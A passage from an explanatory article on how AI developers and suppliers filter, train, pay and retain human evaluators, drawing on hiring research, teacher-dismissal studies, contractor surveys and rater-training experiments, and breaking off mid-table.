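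The first of the two invented programmes reported that its 25 survivors got 82% of gold items right, up from 70% for the original 100 recruits. If that score comes from the same items the manager used to decide whom to drop, and the reliability is 0.5, only about half of the 12-point rise is real, and the survivors' true average is about 76%. The other programme's 80% would also be too high if its recruits had practised on the items in the final test. A fair comparison would need items that neither group had seen.

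### Comparing a filter with a training gain

Suppose training raises everyone's skill by 0.4σ, which is 4 points in the example pool. Keeping the top 20% gives the same gain if ρ is about 0.29, since 0.4 / 1.40 = 0.29. If ρ is 0.5, keeping the top half is enough to match the training. If ρ is 0.7, keeping the top 20% gains more than twice as much as the training.

So a good test with plenty of applicants can easily outdo modest training, but the filter keeps only 20 out of 100 recruits, while training keeps everyone who doesn't quit. The two gains can also add up, because filtering leaves most of the variation in skill. After keeping the top 20% on a test with a ρ of 0.5, the standard deviation of skill among those kept is still about 0.9σ, so many of them still have something to learn.

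### Dismissals and resignations

Selection by attrition depends on both whom the manager dismisses and which evaluators choose to leave, and these can work against each other.

Suppose a manager dismisses the lowest-scoring 20% of 100 evaluators, using a test with a ρ of 0.5. Average skill rises by 0.35 × 0.5σ, or about 0.18σ. Then 30% of the remaining 80 resign, and the better ones are somewhat more likely to go because they get better offers. If the tendency to leave correlates at 0.3 with skill, average skill falls by

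0.3σ × φ(z) / 0.7 = 0.3σ × 0.35 / 0.7 = 0.15σ

The pool has lost 44 people and improved by about 0.03σ, or roughly a quarter of a percentage point. If worse evaluators were more likely to resign (a correlation of −0.3), resignations would add about 0.15σ, for a total gain of about 0.32σ. The dismissals are the same in both cases, so a manager who knows only how many people left can't tell which case applies.

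In ordinary jobs, weaker workers are more likely to leave. *Do Good or Poor Performers Leave* (1987) combined 24 studies of 7,717 people and found an average correlation of −0.28 between performance and turnover. *Another Look at The Relationship Between Performance and Voluntary Turnover* (1994), which covered 55 studies, also found a negative relationship. The relationship was stronger where employers tied rewards to performance, presumably because good workers then had more reason to stay. The 1994 paper also found some support for a U-shaped pattern, in which the best and worst workers are more likely to leave than those in the middle. An intermediary that pays everyone on a project the same rate and promises no further work gives its best evaluators less reason to stay than many of the employers in these studies did.

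Even when weak workers are much more likely to leave, most of the people who leave can be good workers. Washington, DC's public schools rate their teachers under a system called IMPACT and dismiss those with very low ratings. According to The Hechinger Report's *New study shows that firing bad teachers works*, 46% of low performers left, compared with about 13% of teachers rated effective or highly effective. But there were far more good teachers, so about 400 of them left, compared with about 130 low performers.

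*Teacher Turnover, Teacher Quality, and Student Achievement in DCPS* (Adnot, Dee and colleagues, 2017) estimated how replacing the teachers who left the school district affected students' test scores. When low performers left, scores rose by 0.14 standard deviations in reading and 0.21 in maths. The effect of other departures was typically negative, though not statistically significant. Overall, turnover raised maths scores by 0.08 standard deviations. Filtering worked there, but departures the district hadn't asked for probably offset part of the gain.

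### What each method costs

A test costs money for everyone who takes it, including those who fail, while training costs money for everyone who starts, including those who then leave. The costs per evaluator are therefore

filtering: cost of one test / share kept

training: cost of training one person / share who stay

Screening can be very cheap. For *EgoNormia* (2025), a test of how well AI models understand social norms, researchers paid 350 candidates $1 each to take a screening test, and 33% passed. That is about $3 for each person who passed, not counting the cost of writing and marking the test.

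The next table uses invented prices. Both methods raise skill by 0.4σ, so each evaluator makes four fewer mistakes per 100 tasks.

| | Filtering (top 20%, ρ = 0.29) | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per person tested or trained | $10 | $500 |
| Share kept or staying | 20% | 80% |
| Cost per evaluator | $50 | $625 |
| Cost per mistake avoided, 100 tasks each | $12.50 | $156 |
| Cost per mistake avoided, 5,000 tasks each | $0.25 | $3.13 |

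Filtering is cheaper in both cases, but whether training is worth buying at all depends on the number of tasks. Few developers would pay $156 to prevent one wrong rating of a chatbot's tone, but many would pay $3.13 to prevent a wrong judgement about a dangerous answer. Training therefore makes little sense for a project that may end after two days, and much more for a team that will judge the same kind of case for a year.

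Filtering gets more expensive as the manager becomes more selective. At these prices, keeping one applicant in 100 costs $1,000 per evaluator and gains about 0.77σ. Keeping the top 20% and then training them costs about $690 per evaluator, allowing for those who leave, and gains about 0.8σ if selected people learn as much as others. Combining the methods is cheaper here because light filtering provides part of the gain at very little cost.

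Filtering also requires more candidates than the developer needs. A developer that wants 50 condensed matter physicists and finds 60 can drop only ten, which gains less than 0.1σ if it filters with the same test. To improve the group much further, the developer would have to find a better test or teach the people it has.

### Trying out many people and keeping a few

The best-known argument for hiring widely and dismissing most recruits comes from research on schools. In *Searching for Effective Teachers with Imperfect Information*, Staiger and Rockoff (2010) simulated a school system that can't tell good applicants from bad ones, but can see after a year how much each new teacher's pupils have improved. They found that it should dismiss about 80% of new teachers after their first year.

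Their model includes a cost that the simple formula leaves out. Teachers are less effective at first, so every dismissal puts another beginner in front of a class. The main assumptions, based on data from Los Angeles and New York, are as follows:

- The standard deviation of lasting teacher quality is 0.15, measured in standard deviations of pupils' test scores.
- One year's results have a reliability of 0.40.
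- Pupils of first-year teachers gain 0.07 less than pupils of experienced ones, and pupils of second-year teachers 0.02 less.
- Careers last up to 30 years, and 5% of the teachers who pass the first-year review leave each year of their own accord.

The best policy under these assumptions raises the average teacher's effect to about 0.08. In the selection formula, a reliability of 0.40 gives ρ = √0.40 = 0.63, so the top 20% are better than average by 1.40 × 0.63 × 0.15 = 0.13. But about a quarter of teachers at any time are in their first year, and including them brings the average down to about 0.08. Dismissing only the worst 40% gains about 0.045.

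The bar is this high because a school should keep only the newcomers it expects to be better than its average teacher, counting beginners in that average. If the weakest person it keeps is below the average, raising the bar slightly will improve the average. The average rises as the school gets more selective, which raises the bar further.

Staiger and Rockoff also tested how better information would change the gain. A perfect measure of on-the-job performance would raise it from 0.08 to 0.14. A test before hiring with a reliability of only 0.20 would double it from 0.08 to about 0.16, if there were ten applicants for every vacancy left by a teacher who quit voluntarily. The weak test helped more than the perfect measure because the school could use it to reject people before they had taught anyone. This is encouraging for AI developers, who can give applicants a realistic sample of the job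 in an hour, which a school can't easily do.

How far this applies to contractors depends heavily on how long they stay. In the model, a good teacher who passes the first-year review will teach for many more years, which makes up for the many beginners who didn't work out. The best dismissal rate stays above 70% even if the yearly departure rate doubles to 10%. But if half of the retained teachers left each year, the same assumptions would imply dismissing only a little over 40%, for a gain of about 0.015. A contractor pool with rapid turnover is more like the last case, though having beginners may also hurt it less if the work is quick to learn.

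The two economists discuss several objections. People would want higher pay for a job that most of them will lose within a year, but they calculate that even doubling salaries would cost less than the improvement is worth. The new policy would also make average teaching slightly worse for the first two years, and its full benefit would take about ten years to arrive, longer than most AI projects last.

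Another problem is that dismissed teachers might move to other schools. A rejected evaluator can easily move to another intermediary, because several recruit for similar work. The weak candidate described earlier, who has a 12% chance of passing a 20-item test, has a 47% chance of passing at least one of five such tests. If intermediaries don't share results, each will hire some people whom the others have rejected.

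Critics also question whether pupils' test scores measure teaching at all, since some teachers get more motivated pupils. Staiger and Rockoff cite two studies in which schools assigned teachers to classes at random, and the differences between teachers were about the same size. Hanushek, an economist who works on teacher quality, argues that estimates based on test scores are useful mainly for showing how much teachers differ.

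Large reforms have been less encouraging. *Taking Teacher Evaluation to Scale* (Bleiberg, Brunner and colleagues, 2023) studied US states that introduced stricter teacher evaluation at different times. On average the reforms had no detectable effect on achievement, and the data rule out a gain of 0.015 standard deviations or more. No state dismissed anything like 80% of its new teachers, so the study doesn't directly test that policy. Bleiberg and colleagues suggest that the reasons include political opposition, a lack of capacity, and a failure to raise pay to offset lower job security. The contrast with Washington suggests that measuring people achieves little unless managers act on the results and can find better replacements.

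Repeating the filter every year brings smaller and smaller gains. Steve Scullen of Drake University and colleagues simulated companies that dismissed their lowest-rated workers every year for 30 years. Newswise reported that the workforce's average potential improved by about 16% a year for the first two years, by 2% in year six, and not at all after year 20. As the workforce improves, the lowest-rated workers become harder to replace with someone better. The simulation left out effects on morale and recruitment, which could reduce even the early gains.

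### Untested skills, experience and unclear instructions

The simple formula treats skill as one quantity, but evaluating AI systems takes several skills. Suppose a qualifying test correlates at 0.6 with spotting factual errors and at 0.1 with noticing flattery. Keeping the top 20% of scorers raises the group's average on the first skill by 0.84σ and on the second by only 0.14σ. The manager will see excellent test scores but may not find out for months that the new evaluators are little better than the old ones at noticing flattery. Training can also leave some skills unimproved if the trainer teaches only what the gold items cover.

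The formula also treats each person's skill as fixed. Evaluators usually learn something from doing the job, so a programme that keeps replacing them loses experience. And filtering can't find a skill that nobody in the pool has yet. If a developer has just written a new policy on medical advice, someone has to explain it to the evaluators, although a test might identify those who will learn it fastest.

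Some errors come from the task and would remain even with the best people available. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated text-classification tasks from 14 political science studies, using 100 texts from each. They coded the texts themselves and gave the same instructions to 165 crowd workers and 13 language models. Disagreement among the crowd workers and among the models was also higher on the texts that the three researchers disagreed about. When the researchers clarified a vague set of instructions, the human coders agreed more with each other and with the models. A manager who had blamed the earlier disagreement on poor judgement would have dismissed people because of badly written instructions, and their replacements would have disagreed about the same texts.

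## Who stays and who leaves in a contractor pool?

Contractor pools lose people for reasons other than poor judgement, such as when they dismiss someone for misreading bad instructions. A contractor also has to be free when a project starts, work fast enough, put up with weeks of silence between projects and avoid any suspicion of cheating. Each of these requirements removes some people who judge AI answers well.

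Most public information about this process comes from workers. *You Could Be Next* (Dzieza, 2026), the article for The Verge and New York Magazine in which Katya's story first appeared, draws on interviews with more than 30 workers. Another main source is a survey by a trade union and an advocacy group. Neither source measured how accurate the workers' judgements were, so they suggest what kind of person each step favours, but not how much it raises or lowers the quality of the pool.

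### A survey of American data workers

AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* is based on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025 and interviews with 15 of them. AWU-CWA is the Alphabet Workers Union, a branch of the Communications Workers of America for people who work for Google's parent company or its suppliers.

| Subject | Answers |
|---|---|
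| Pay for time spent on qualifying tests | 53% get none |
| Pay for training time | 26% get none |
| Effectiveness of training | 15% highly effective, 49% moderately, 36% not effective |
| Tasks they lack adequate training for | 20% several times a day, 26% several times a week, 37% at least once a month, 13% never |
| Measures for staying in good standing | 14% completely clear, 50% somewhat unclear, 36% very unclear |
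| Suspension from work | 31% have experienced it, and 88% of those got no pay meanwhile |

The researchers recruited people through social media and workers' networks, so those with complaints were probably more likely to respond. The union also campaigns for better pay and conditions for some of these workers.

Some of the results sound worse in the summary than in the detailed answers. According to the summary, 87% of respondents regularly get tasks for which they lack adequate training, but that figure seems to include everyone who didn't answer "never". In the detailed answers, 46% said this happens at least several times a week, which is still high. The three answers about clarity add up to 100%, so there was apparently no option for people who found the measures mostly clear.

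Most respondents also weren't in a contractor pool in the strict sense, since 19% were independent contractors and the rest were employees of suppliers such as Telus and GlobalLogic. Median pay was $15 an hour, far below the $85 average that Mercor has reported. Among independent contractors, 56% got no pay for training time, compared with 10% of full-time employees. The overall figure of 26% may understate how common unpaid training is in contractor pools, although the sample included only about 30 independent contractors.

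### Getting in

Katya interviewed with an AI, and Mercor offered her a job a few weeks later. She has since applied for dozens of projects and got three, which Dzieza calls a typical ratio. An intermediary that automates its interviews has little reason to limit how many it holds, and Mercor pays referral bonuses of several hundred dollars to bring in more candidates.

An interview can show whether people know their field and can explain it. In the hiring research described earlier, structured interviews predicted job performance better than the other methods listed. That finding may not apply to Mercor's interview, because a structured interview puts the same questions to every candidate and marks the answers by the same standard, while Mercor's interviewer asked Katya specific questions about her own CV. To find out whether such an interview picks good evaluators, Mercor would have to compare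 people's interview results with the accuracy of their later ratings.

Many candidates must also take a qualifying test, often without pay, which puts off people with good alternatives. Suppose an unpaid test takes two hours, one candidate in five passes, and those who pass get 20 hours of work at $30 an hour. Someone who could earn $25 an hour elsewhere gives up $50 for a one-in-five chance of earning an extra $100. Someone with no other work gives up no earnings for a one-in-five chance of $600. The test also puts off people who expect to fail, which helps the intermediary. The candidate who could earn $25 an hour elsewhere would find it worthwhile if they thought they had a better than even chance of passing.

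That calculation assumes that passing leads to work. A worker who had used several platforms, including Scale AI's Outlier, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that people can pass an unpaid test, qualify and then get no tasks.

Once a contractor has qualified, availability starts to matter. Katya learned at 6:30 on a Sunday evening that the second induction call would start in 45 minutes. More than half of the workers surveyed had another job, and someone on an evening shift could easily have missed that call.

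### Working against the clock

On Katya's second project, managers would announce that tasks were coming in half an hour, and contractors dropped whatever they were doing to grab as many as they could before the batch ran out. This rewards people who are always online and work quickly.

It also changes whose judgement counts most. If a pool has ten careful evaluators who take ten minutes per task and get 85% right, and ten quick ones who take five minutes and get 75% right, the average evaluator is right 80% of the time. But if everyone works until the batch runs out, the quick ones do two-thirds of the tasks, and only about 78% of the judgements are right. A manager could prevent this by giving everyone the same quota, but the batch would take longer to finish.

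Time limits put pressure on careful people too. In the survey, 69% of respondents had a target time for each task, and more than half of them felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. One Telus worker described being paid for five minutes to check a YouTube video that might last three hours.

Nearly every Mercor worker Dzieza interviewed said that as projects went on, demands grew while pay and the time allowed shrank. Chris (a pseudonym), a former television writer, saw colleagues admit in the project's chat that they had gone over the target time, and the next day they were gone. Chris began to switch off the time-tracking software and read the instructions unpaid.

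Unrecorded work like this makes a time limit look more reasonable than it is. If a task takes four hours and contractors record three, their manager has evidence that three hours is enough. A contractor who records all four looks slow and may lose the job to someone who is no better at it but works the extra hour for free.

Contractors also have to tolerate uncertain work, because AI developers buy data in batches. For example, a developer that finds its model weak at chemistry asks a supplier for chemists. It then pauses the project to see how their work affects the model, and may decide that it now wants only organic chemists, or biologists. People who can't afford gaps in their income or who have steadier offers may leave. Those who wait for the next batch may be excellent, but a developer can't infer much about their judgement from their willingness to wait.

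### Catching contractors who use AI

Shorter deadlines also make cheating more tempting. A retail specialist working for Mercor had to invent requests that a model couldn't handle. When the target time per task fell from eight hours to three and a half, she asked chatbots how to write a request that would defeat them. She then had another chatbot check whether the result sounded like AI and, if so, make it sound more human.

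Suppliers ban contractors from using AI because they are selling human expertise. Cox interviewed three contractors on OpenAI projects in 2026, two of whom worked for Mercor. Two of the three said that employers had dismissed people for using AI, and one called it "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP". One contractor admitted using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor confirmed that its contracts forbid the use of language models on projects, and said it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used them. The ban and the dismissals are well supported, but it is much less certain how many contractors use AI, since the claim that "tons" have been caught comes from one worker.

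The instructions for reviewers forbid them to use AI detectors such as GPTZero, on the grounds that these are unreliable, or even the writing aid Grammarly. To find contractors who used AI, reviewers instead look for repetitive words, punctuation typical of AI, and work finished very quickly. Some contractors who write quickly and often use dashes will fit that description without having used AI.

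Suppose contractors used AI for 50 of 1,000 submissions. A reviewer who spots 80% of these and wrongly suspects 5% of the rest will flag 40 submissions correctly and about 48 wrongly. If contractors had used AI for 200 of the submissions, the same reviewer would flag 160 correctly and 40 wrongly. So a reviewer's flags can be mostly wrong on one project and mostly right on another, even if the reviewer's skill stays the same.

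The instructions tell reviewers to judge the overall pattern, which should reduce false alarms. Checking several pieces of work by the same person would also help, but less than it might seem, because someone whose natural style resembles a chatbot's will look suspicious every time.

### Secrecy and mistaken removals

OpenAI's reviewers must not explain their suspicions, which makes mistakes hard to correct, because an honest contractor can't answer an accusation without knowing what it is.

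In one case from the survey interviews, Outlier suspended a worker for three months for breaking its community guidelines. The worker complained, received what looked like a standard reply, and returned only when a manager who knew them intervened. They concluded that software had flagged the account for no good reason. Krista Pawloski, who works on Amazon Mechanical Turk, said platforms justify their silence as protection against scammers, but that "you don't punish the good people to punish the bad people".

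Workers at Surge AI, another supplier, may not learn that they have lost their jobs. Dzieza reports that they log in and find no tasks, which happens so often that they call it "the dash of death". One man who was teaching voice models to respond with suitable emotion wondered whether he had lost the work because he had done too much of it or because his quality had slipped. If his ratings had been poor, losing the job gave him no information that would make him a better evaluator elsewhere.

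A supplier could keep secret how it detects cheating, such as the use of AI text, and still tell evaluators about mistakes of judgement, such as missing an invented citation. If the mistake was on a hidden gold item, the evaluator may describe the item to others, and the supplier then has to replace it. But without such explanations, contractors have to guess what a good judgement is. A worker who had been on several platforms asked AWU-CWA and TechEquity how anyone could improve without knowing why their work had been rejected.

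### A contractor who chose bad answers on purpose

Some people who pass the tests don't want the project to succeed. A fourth contractor, who had trained models for various AI companies, told Cox that they sabotaged the training by choosing between answers at random or picking the worst one. They felt guilty about doing this kind of work, but weren't sure the sabotage made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating too. This is one anonymous person's account, so it doesn't show how common sabotage is.

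A qualifying test won't keep out a saboteur, who may score very well on it because reliably picking the worse answer requires knowing which one is better. Hidden gold items would catch both saboteurs and contractors who choose at random, if they couldn't tell the items from ordinary work. Someone choosing at random between two answers has only about a 0.6% chance of getting at least 16 out of 20 right. Showing the same comparison twice would expose only the random choices, because a saboteur can pick the worse answer both times.

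More training wouldn't help either, since the saboteur already knows how to do the job. Better treatment might help if the saboteur resents the employer, but it would do little for someone who objects to AI itself.

### Reported failures at suppliers

Scale AI had a larger problem with cheats. The magazine Inc. obtained internal documents about the company's "Bulba Experts" programme, which was supposed to use experts in relevant fields to train Google's AI systems. Futurism's summary of Inc.'s findings says that between March 2023 and April 2024 contractors flooded the programme with what the documents called spam: gibberish, incorrect information and AI-written reasoning. In many cases the spammers still got paid.

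A Scale spokesperson quoted in ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025) said the story was full of inaccuracies and that the company had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam" before delivering anything to customers. Both accounts could be partly true, because large amounts of spam could have entered the programme without reaching Google. An outsider would need the delivered data to check. Gibberish is easier to remove than plausible but incorrect information, so a safeguard could catch most of the spam and still miss the most harmful part.

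According to TechBriefly, Scale also kept a spreadsheet called "Good and Bad Folks", which it had left open to the public, that sorted dozens of its contractors into "high quality" and "cheating". Neither label fits an honest contractor who makes mistakes and could learn to avoid them.

Complaints about Scale's work continued after Meta invested in the company. Villpress' *Cracks are forming in Meta's partnership with Scale AI*, a copy of a TechCrunch article, cites several unnamed sources who said researchers in Meta's TBD Labs regarded Scale's data as low quality and preferred to work with Surge and Mercor. The researchers' preference doesn't measure quality, and it is weak evidence against contractor pools, since Surge and Mercor use them too. Scale built its business on a large, low-cost workforce for simple labelling, so the complaint may have more to do with whom it recruited.

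### What a pool does well

Developers can use contractor pools to find people whom almost none of them would employ permanently. Dzieza found listings for chefs, wildlife-conservation scientists, private investigators and rental-counter clerks, and one for experts in the humour of North American teenagers. Pools can also be very large. One Mercor project for Meta had about 5,000 people tagging the contents of Instagram videos.

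Keeping a permanent team through the pauses would be expensive. A developer that employed 40 chemists full-time at $85 an hour would pay them about $1.1 million during an eight-week gap. With a contractor pool, it would pay them nothing during the gap and could hire biologists instead.

Still, two-thirds of the survey's respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid when no tasks were available.

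Remote work with flexible hours also brings in people whom an office job would exclude. In the survey, 34% reported a disability, and others valued being able to fit work around caring for children or relatives. Besides being good for the workers, this variety could improve oversight, since people with different lives and training are less likely to miss the same things.

Quick removal is valuable too. A saboteur or spammer can submit hundreds of bad judgements in a week, and a supplier that needed months to dismiss them would have to find and discard far more work. But quick removal also means the supplier loses little when it dismisses a contractor who was wrongly accused. It can replace them the next day and may never learn of the mistake.

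Suppliers have a legal reason not to train their contractors. Lawyers filed three class actions against Mercor within about six months, arguing that it wrongly treats its workers as independent contractors. Lawyers in such suits argue partly that the company trains people for work they can do only on its platform, so a supplier that taught its contractors more might strengthen the case that they are employees. One rater in Ohio said that employers "suggest" training instead of requiring it, to avoid paying for the time.

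### When turnover does harm

In 2013, Park and Shaw combined many studies of turnover and organisational performance. Organisations with more resignations performed somewhat worse (a correlation of −0.15), as did those with more layoffs (−0.17), but individual dismissals were almost unrelated to performance (−0.01). These are correlations, and a failing organisation may also drive people away. Still, the pattern makes sense because managers can choose to dismiss weak workers, while resignations and layoffs also remove good ones.

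By this standard, much of the turnover in a contractor pool is harmful. When a developer cancels a project, everyone on it loses their work, however accurate they were. A supplier could invite the best people to the next project, but contractors told Dzieza that managers often just post a link and let thousands apply again. Confidentiality agreements also prevent contractors from telling the next employer what they did. A good record on one project may therefore do little to help an evaluator get another.

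Clear procedures can limit the damage from turnover. Ton and Huckman (2008) studied four years of turnover at the stores of an American retail chain. On average, stores with higher turnover had lower profit margins and worse customer service. But turnover did no detectable harm in stores whose managers kept strictly to standard procedures, presumably because newcomers could do the job by following them. A clear, stable rubric might help a contractor pool in the same way, but the projects that workers describe often lack one. A fact checker in Florida told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that instructions often go through three or four revisions in quick succession, and guessed that poor instructions cause 75% of unusable work.

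Better conditions might persuade good evaluators to stay. When good evaluators resign, a supplier can lose much of what it gains by dismissing weak ones. In Business Insider's *Pay cuts, poaching, and pivoting*, five current and former Scale contractors described pay cuts, long unpaid induction sessions and a shortage of work, and said that more people were leaving.

Mercor's Nova project is a rough test of who accepts a pay cut. In November 2025 Mercor ended the Instagram project, which paid $21 an hour, and invited its contractors to join Nova at $16. Workers said the job was exactly the same. VnExpress' *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* reports that Mercor said Nova would provide "greater earning stability and consistent access to work". Thousands joined. Katya, who was also invited, was appalled by the rate and decided the work wasn't worth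 the money. She applied for a job at a coffee shop, but then one of her other projects started again.

Nobody has published a comparison of the ratings from before and after the cut. People with better options were presumably more likely to refuse, but those options may depend on where they live or what else they can do, not on how well they tag videos.

### Does higher pay buy better judgement?

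Experiments suggest that paying more per task mostly gets people to do more work. Mason and Watts (2009) paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk different amounts to put traffic-camera images in the right order. Those paid more completed more sets but were no more accurate. They also believed their work was worth more, so they felt no better rewarded than the others, which may explain why they didn't take more care.

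Bonuses for accuracy can work better. Ho, Slivkins and colleagues (2015) ran randomised experiments on the same site and found that such bonuses improved quality on some tasks, including proofreading, but not on others. They concluded that a bonus helps only when extra effort improves the work and the bonus is large enough to notice. A bonus might therefore persuade a medical evaluator to look up citations they would otherwise accept, but it would do little for one who can't tell whether a cited study supports the claim.

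Short experiments like these can't measure how pay affects who applies for a job or who is still there a year later. Higher pay could improve a pool by attracting and keeping better evaluators, even if it made no individual more accurate. But pay alone may not be enough. Four people who worked for Uber's AI training business told Business Insider that it paid more per hour than similar jobs they had held before, but the article, *Uber & Google AI training contractors tell of long hours* (Bitter, 2026), also reports chaotic scheduling and dismissals that the workers found hard to understand. A supplier that pays well but dismisses people for reasons unrelated to accuracy can lose the good evaluators its pay attracted.

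## What does training change in an evaluator?

A bonus won't help an evaluator who can't tell whether a cited study supports a medical claim, but training might. Training can improve evaluators' sensitivity to flaws, or it can just lower their threshold for calling an answer bad, so that they mark down more answers whether or not those answers are flawed. Either change can raise a test score, so a trainer needs more than the average score to find out what people have learned.

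### The steps of a training programme

Suppose a developer wants 40 people to judge whether answers to medical questions are harmful. A full training programme might have six steps:

1. The trainer writes a shared standard, such as "an answer is harmful if someone who followed it could be injured, even if it also recommends seeing a doctor".
2. The trainer goes through worked examples, including borderline ones. One might give the correct adult dose of ibuprofen to a parent who asked about a small child.
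3. Evaluators practise on gold items, committing themselves to a judgement before they see the expert's.
4. The trainer gives calibration feedback on each item. "Wrong" teaches very little, while "this trial doesn't exist, so search for the title first" gives the evaluator something to do next time.
5. Evaluators who judged the same item differently explain their reasons to each other. The trainer settles the question and rewrites the standard if its wording caused the dispute.
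6. Weeks or months later, the trainer rechecks everyone on new gold items and goes back over the standard with those whose judgement has shifted.

Projects that pay crowds of people to label text usually give workers only a sentence or two about each label, according to *Better Crowdcoding* (Budak, Garrett and Sude, 2021). A few add a detailed written standard, called a codebook, and even fewer add practice.

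### Seven practice posts

Budak and colleagues ran two randomised experiments to test the effects of a codebook and a little practice. Participants labelled 30 online posts as civil or uncivil, and there were 15 of each. Four trained undergraduates had made the answer key by labelling the posts independently, then discussing every disagreement until they reached a consensus.

All participants saw a short description of the two labels. A random half also got the 572-word codebook that the undergraduates had used, with a summary next to each post. Separately, a random half practised on seven other posts and learned after each one whether they were right and why. The session took about 15 minutes.

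Among 217 students, average accuracy didn't differ significantly between the four groups. Among 677 crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, it rose from 67% with the labels alone to 73% with both the codebook and practice.

| Instructions | Crowdworkers' odds of a correct label, relative to labels only | Crowdworkers' alpha | Students' alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
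| Codebook | 1.18 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Practice | 1.33 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Codebook and practice | 1.37 | 0.38 | 0.24 |

Practice helped the crowdworkers more than the codebook did, and adding the codebook to practice made little further difference. Evaluators who are sent a long policy document may therefore learn less from it than their trainer expects.

After training, crowdworkers were more accurate but agreed with each other hardly any more than before. This is possible because coders can agree on a wrong label as well as a right one. Suppose 30% of coders label an uncivil post correctly before training and 70% do so afterwards. Two coders picked at random agree 58% of the time in both cases, even though most coders now label the post correctly.

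Budak and colleagues also used their data to simulate labelling posts by majority vote. They drew 50 people from each group, varied the number of raters per post from 1 to 31, and ran each version 1,000 times. When three crowdworkers who had practised rated each post, the majority was right 77% of the time. Crowdworkers given only the labels or the codebook never reached 75% with any number of raters. With labels alone, accuracy peaked at five raters and then fell.

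The three researchers suspect that regular crowdworkers share labelling habits, so that extra votes repeat the same mistakes. Larger groups of students, who presumably had fewer such habits, did better even without training. If this explanation is right, training helps partly by making evaluators less likely to share the same errors.

The simulation also priced each option by multiplying the workers' total time, including training, by $15 an hour. The costs below are for three crowdworkers on each of the 30 posts.

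| Instructions and division of work | Total time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Practice, with a few people doing most of the labelling | 1 hour 40 minutes | $25 |
| Practice, with everyone equally likely to take a post | 2 hours 36 minutes | $39 |
| Codebook and practice, everyone equally likely to take a post | 4 hours 1 minute | $60 |

Practice costs less per label when a few people do most of the labelling, because fewer people need to be taught. Skipping instruction was best for a buyer who valued each percentage point of accuracy at only $1. At most higher values, practice without the codebook was best. A buyer willing to pay $50 a point should have hired 25 practised raters for every post.

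### More perceptive or just stricter?

In both experiments, practice made people more willing to call any post uncivil. They correctly identified more of the uncivil posts, but they also labelled more civil posts as uncivil.

Among the students, practice multiplied the odds of a correct label by 1.33 for uncivil posts and by 0.63 for civil ones. Their threshold changed, so that they labeled posts uncivil more readily, but there is no sign that they got better at telling the two kinds of post apart. Under a common variant of signal detection theory, which replaces the bell curves with similarly shaped logistic curves, the product of these two numbers measures the change in sensitivity. A product above 1 would mean that sensitivity had improved. Here it is 0.84, though the shortfall may be due to chance.

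The crowdworkers did become more accurate, but a lower threshold for flagging posts could in principle produce a gain of that size by itself. Suppose an untrained coder flags 42% of uncivil posts and 8% of civil ones. On a test with equal numbers of each, this coder is right 67% of the time. If the threshold drops enough for the coder to flag 73% of uncivil posts, and sensitivity stays the same (a d′ of about 1.2), the coder will also flag 27% of civil ones, and accuracy will rise to 73%.

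Whether that is an improvement depends on the job. If only 10 of 1,000 posts are uncivil, the untrained coder catches about four of them and wrongly flags 79 others, while the trained coder catches about seven and wrongly flags 267. A safety team that can recheck every flag might accept the extra false flags, but a forum that deletes flagged posts automatically probably shouldn't.

The practice items may have caused some of the shift. Five of the seven practice posts were uncivil, compared with half of the test posts, so people may have learned to expect incivility. Budak and colleagues acknowledge that a different mix could have changed the results. A trainer can reduce this risk by including plenty of harmless items that look harmful, such as a blunt but accurate answer about overdoses, and explaining why each is acceptable.

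### Training people to use the same scale

Employers have long had a similar problem with managers who rate their staff, since one manager's 3 out of 5 can be another's 4. In 1981, Bernardin and Buckley proposed a remedy called frame-of-reference training. In a typical session of about 45 minutes, the trainer tells trainees what each quality they will rate means and what weak, average and strong performance look like. The trainees then rate a video of someone at work and compare their ratings, and the trainer explains which ratings the person should have received.

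Woehr and Huffcutt's 1994 review, *Rater training for performance appraisal*, organised the research on frame-of-reference training and three other kinds of rater training. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) updated that review with more than four times as many studies and concluded that frame-of-reference training makes ratings more accurate. The gains were largest in how accurately raters noted what people had done and in a measure called differential accuracy.

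Differential accuracy is roughly the correlation between a rater's scores and experts' scores for different people on the same quality. If experts give three employees 2, 3 and 4 for leadership and a manager gives them 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is perfect even though the manager scores everyone a point too high. Raters therefore can't improve their differential accuracy by becoming stricter by the same amount with everyone, so a gain in it is better evidence of improved sensitivity than anything in the civility experiments.

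Teaching people the standard seems to work better than warning them about common mistakes. Pulakos (1983), in *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, randomly assigned 108 people to accuracy training, training about rating errors, both or neither, and had them rate people on video. Accuracy training made ratings more accurate and less lenient. Error training reduced the halo effect, in which one strong impression affects every rating of a person, but didn't improve accuracy. People who received both kinds did worse than those who received accuracy training alone.

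An AI developer could easily repeat this mistake by telling evaluators not to favour long answers. Some would then mark down long answers that deserved to win. The developer could instead show them a long answer that is better than a short one and another that is worse, and explain why in each case. This would give evaluators something other than length to judge by.

Much of the benefit of training may come from practice. *Rater training*, an experiment that separated the parts of frame-of-reference training, found that repeated practice ratings improved accuracy even against a more demanding control group than earlier studies had used.

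But the method doesn't always work. Maniar randomly assigned 47 surgeons to this kind of training or none before they assessed trainees' suturing and knot-tying (*The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity of technical skill assessments*). Training had no significant effect. Surgeons may already share a standard for a good knot, which would leave little to teach, but a trial this small would also miss a moderate improvement more than half the time.

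### A trial with scientific reviewers

Rating a short video or post is easier than much of what AI evaluators do. Peer review, in which scientists check each other's papers before publication, is closer to judging a long technical answer, because the reviewer has to find errors that nobody has pointed out.

In *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Schroter, Black and colleagues tested training on 609 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ. They inserted 14 errors, nine of them major, into three published papers. After everyone had reviewed the first paper, a random third attended a one-day workshop, another third received a package of exercises to do at home, and the rest got no training. The second paper arrived two to three months later and the third about six months after that.

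| | No training | Workshop | Home exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
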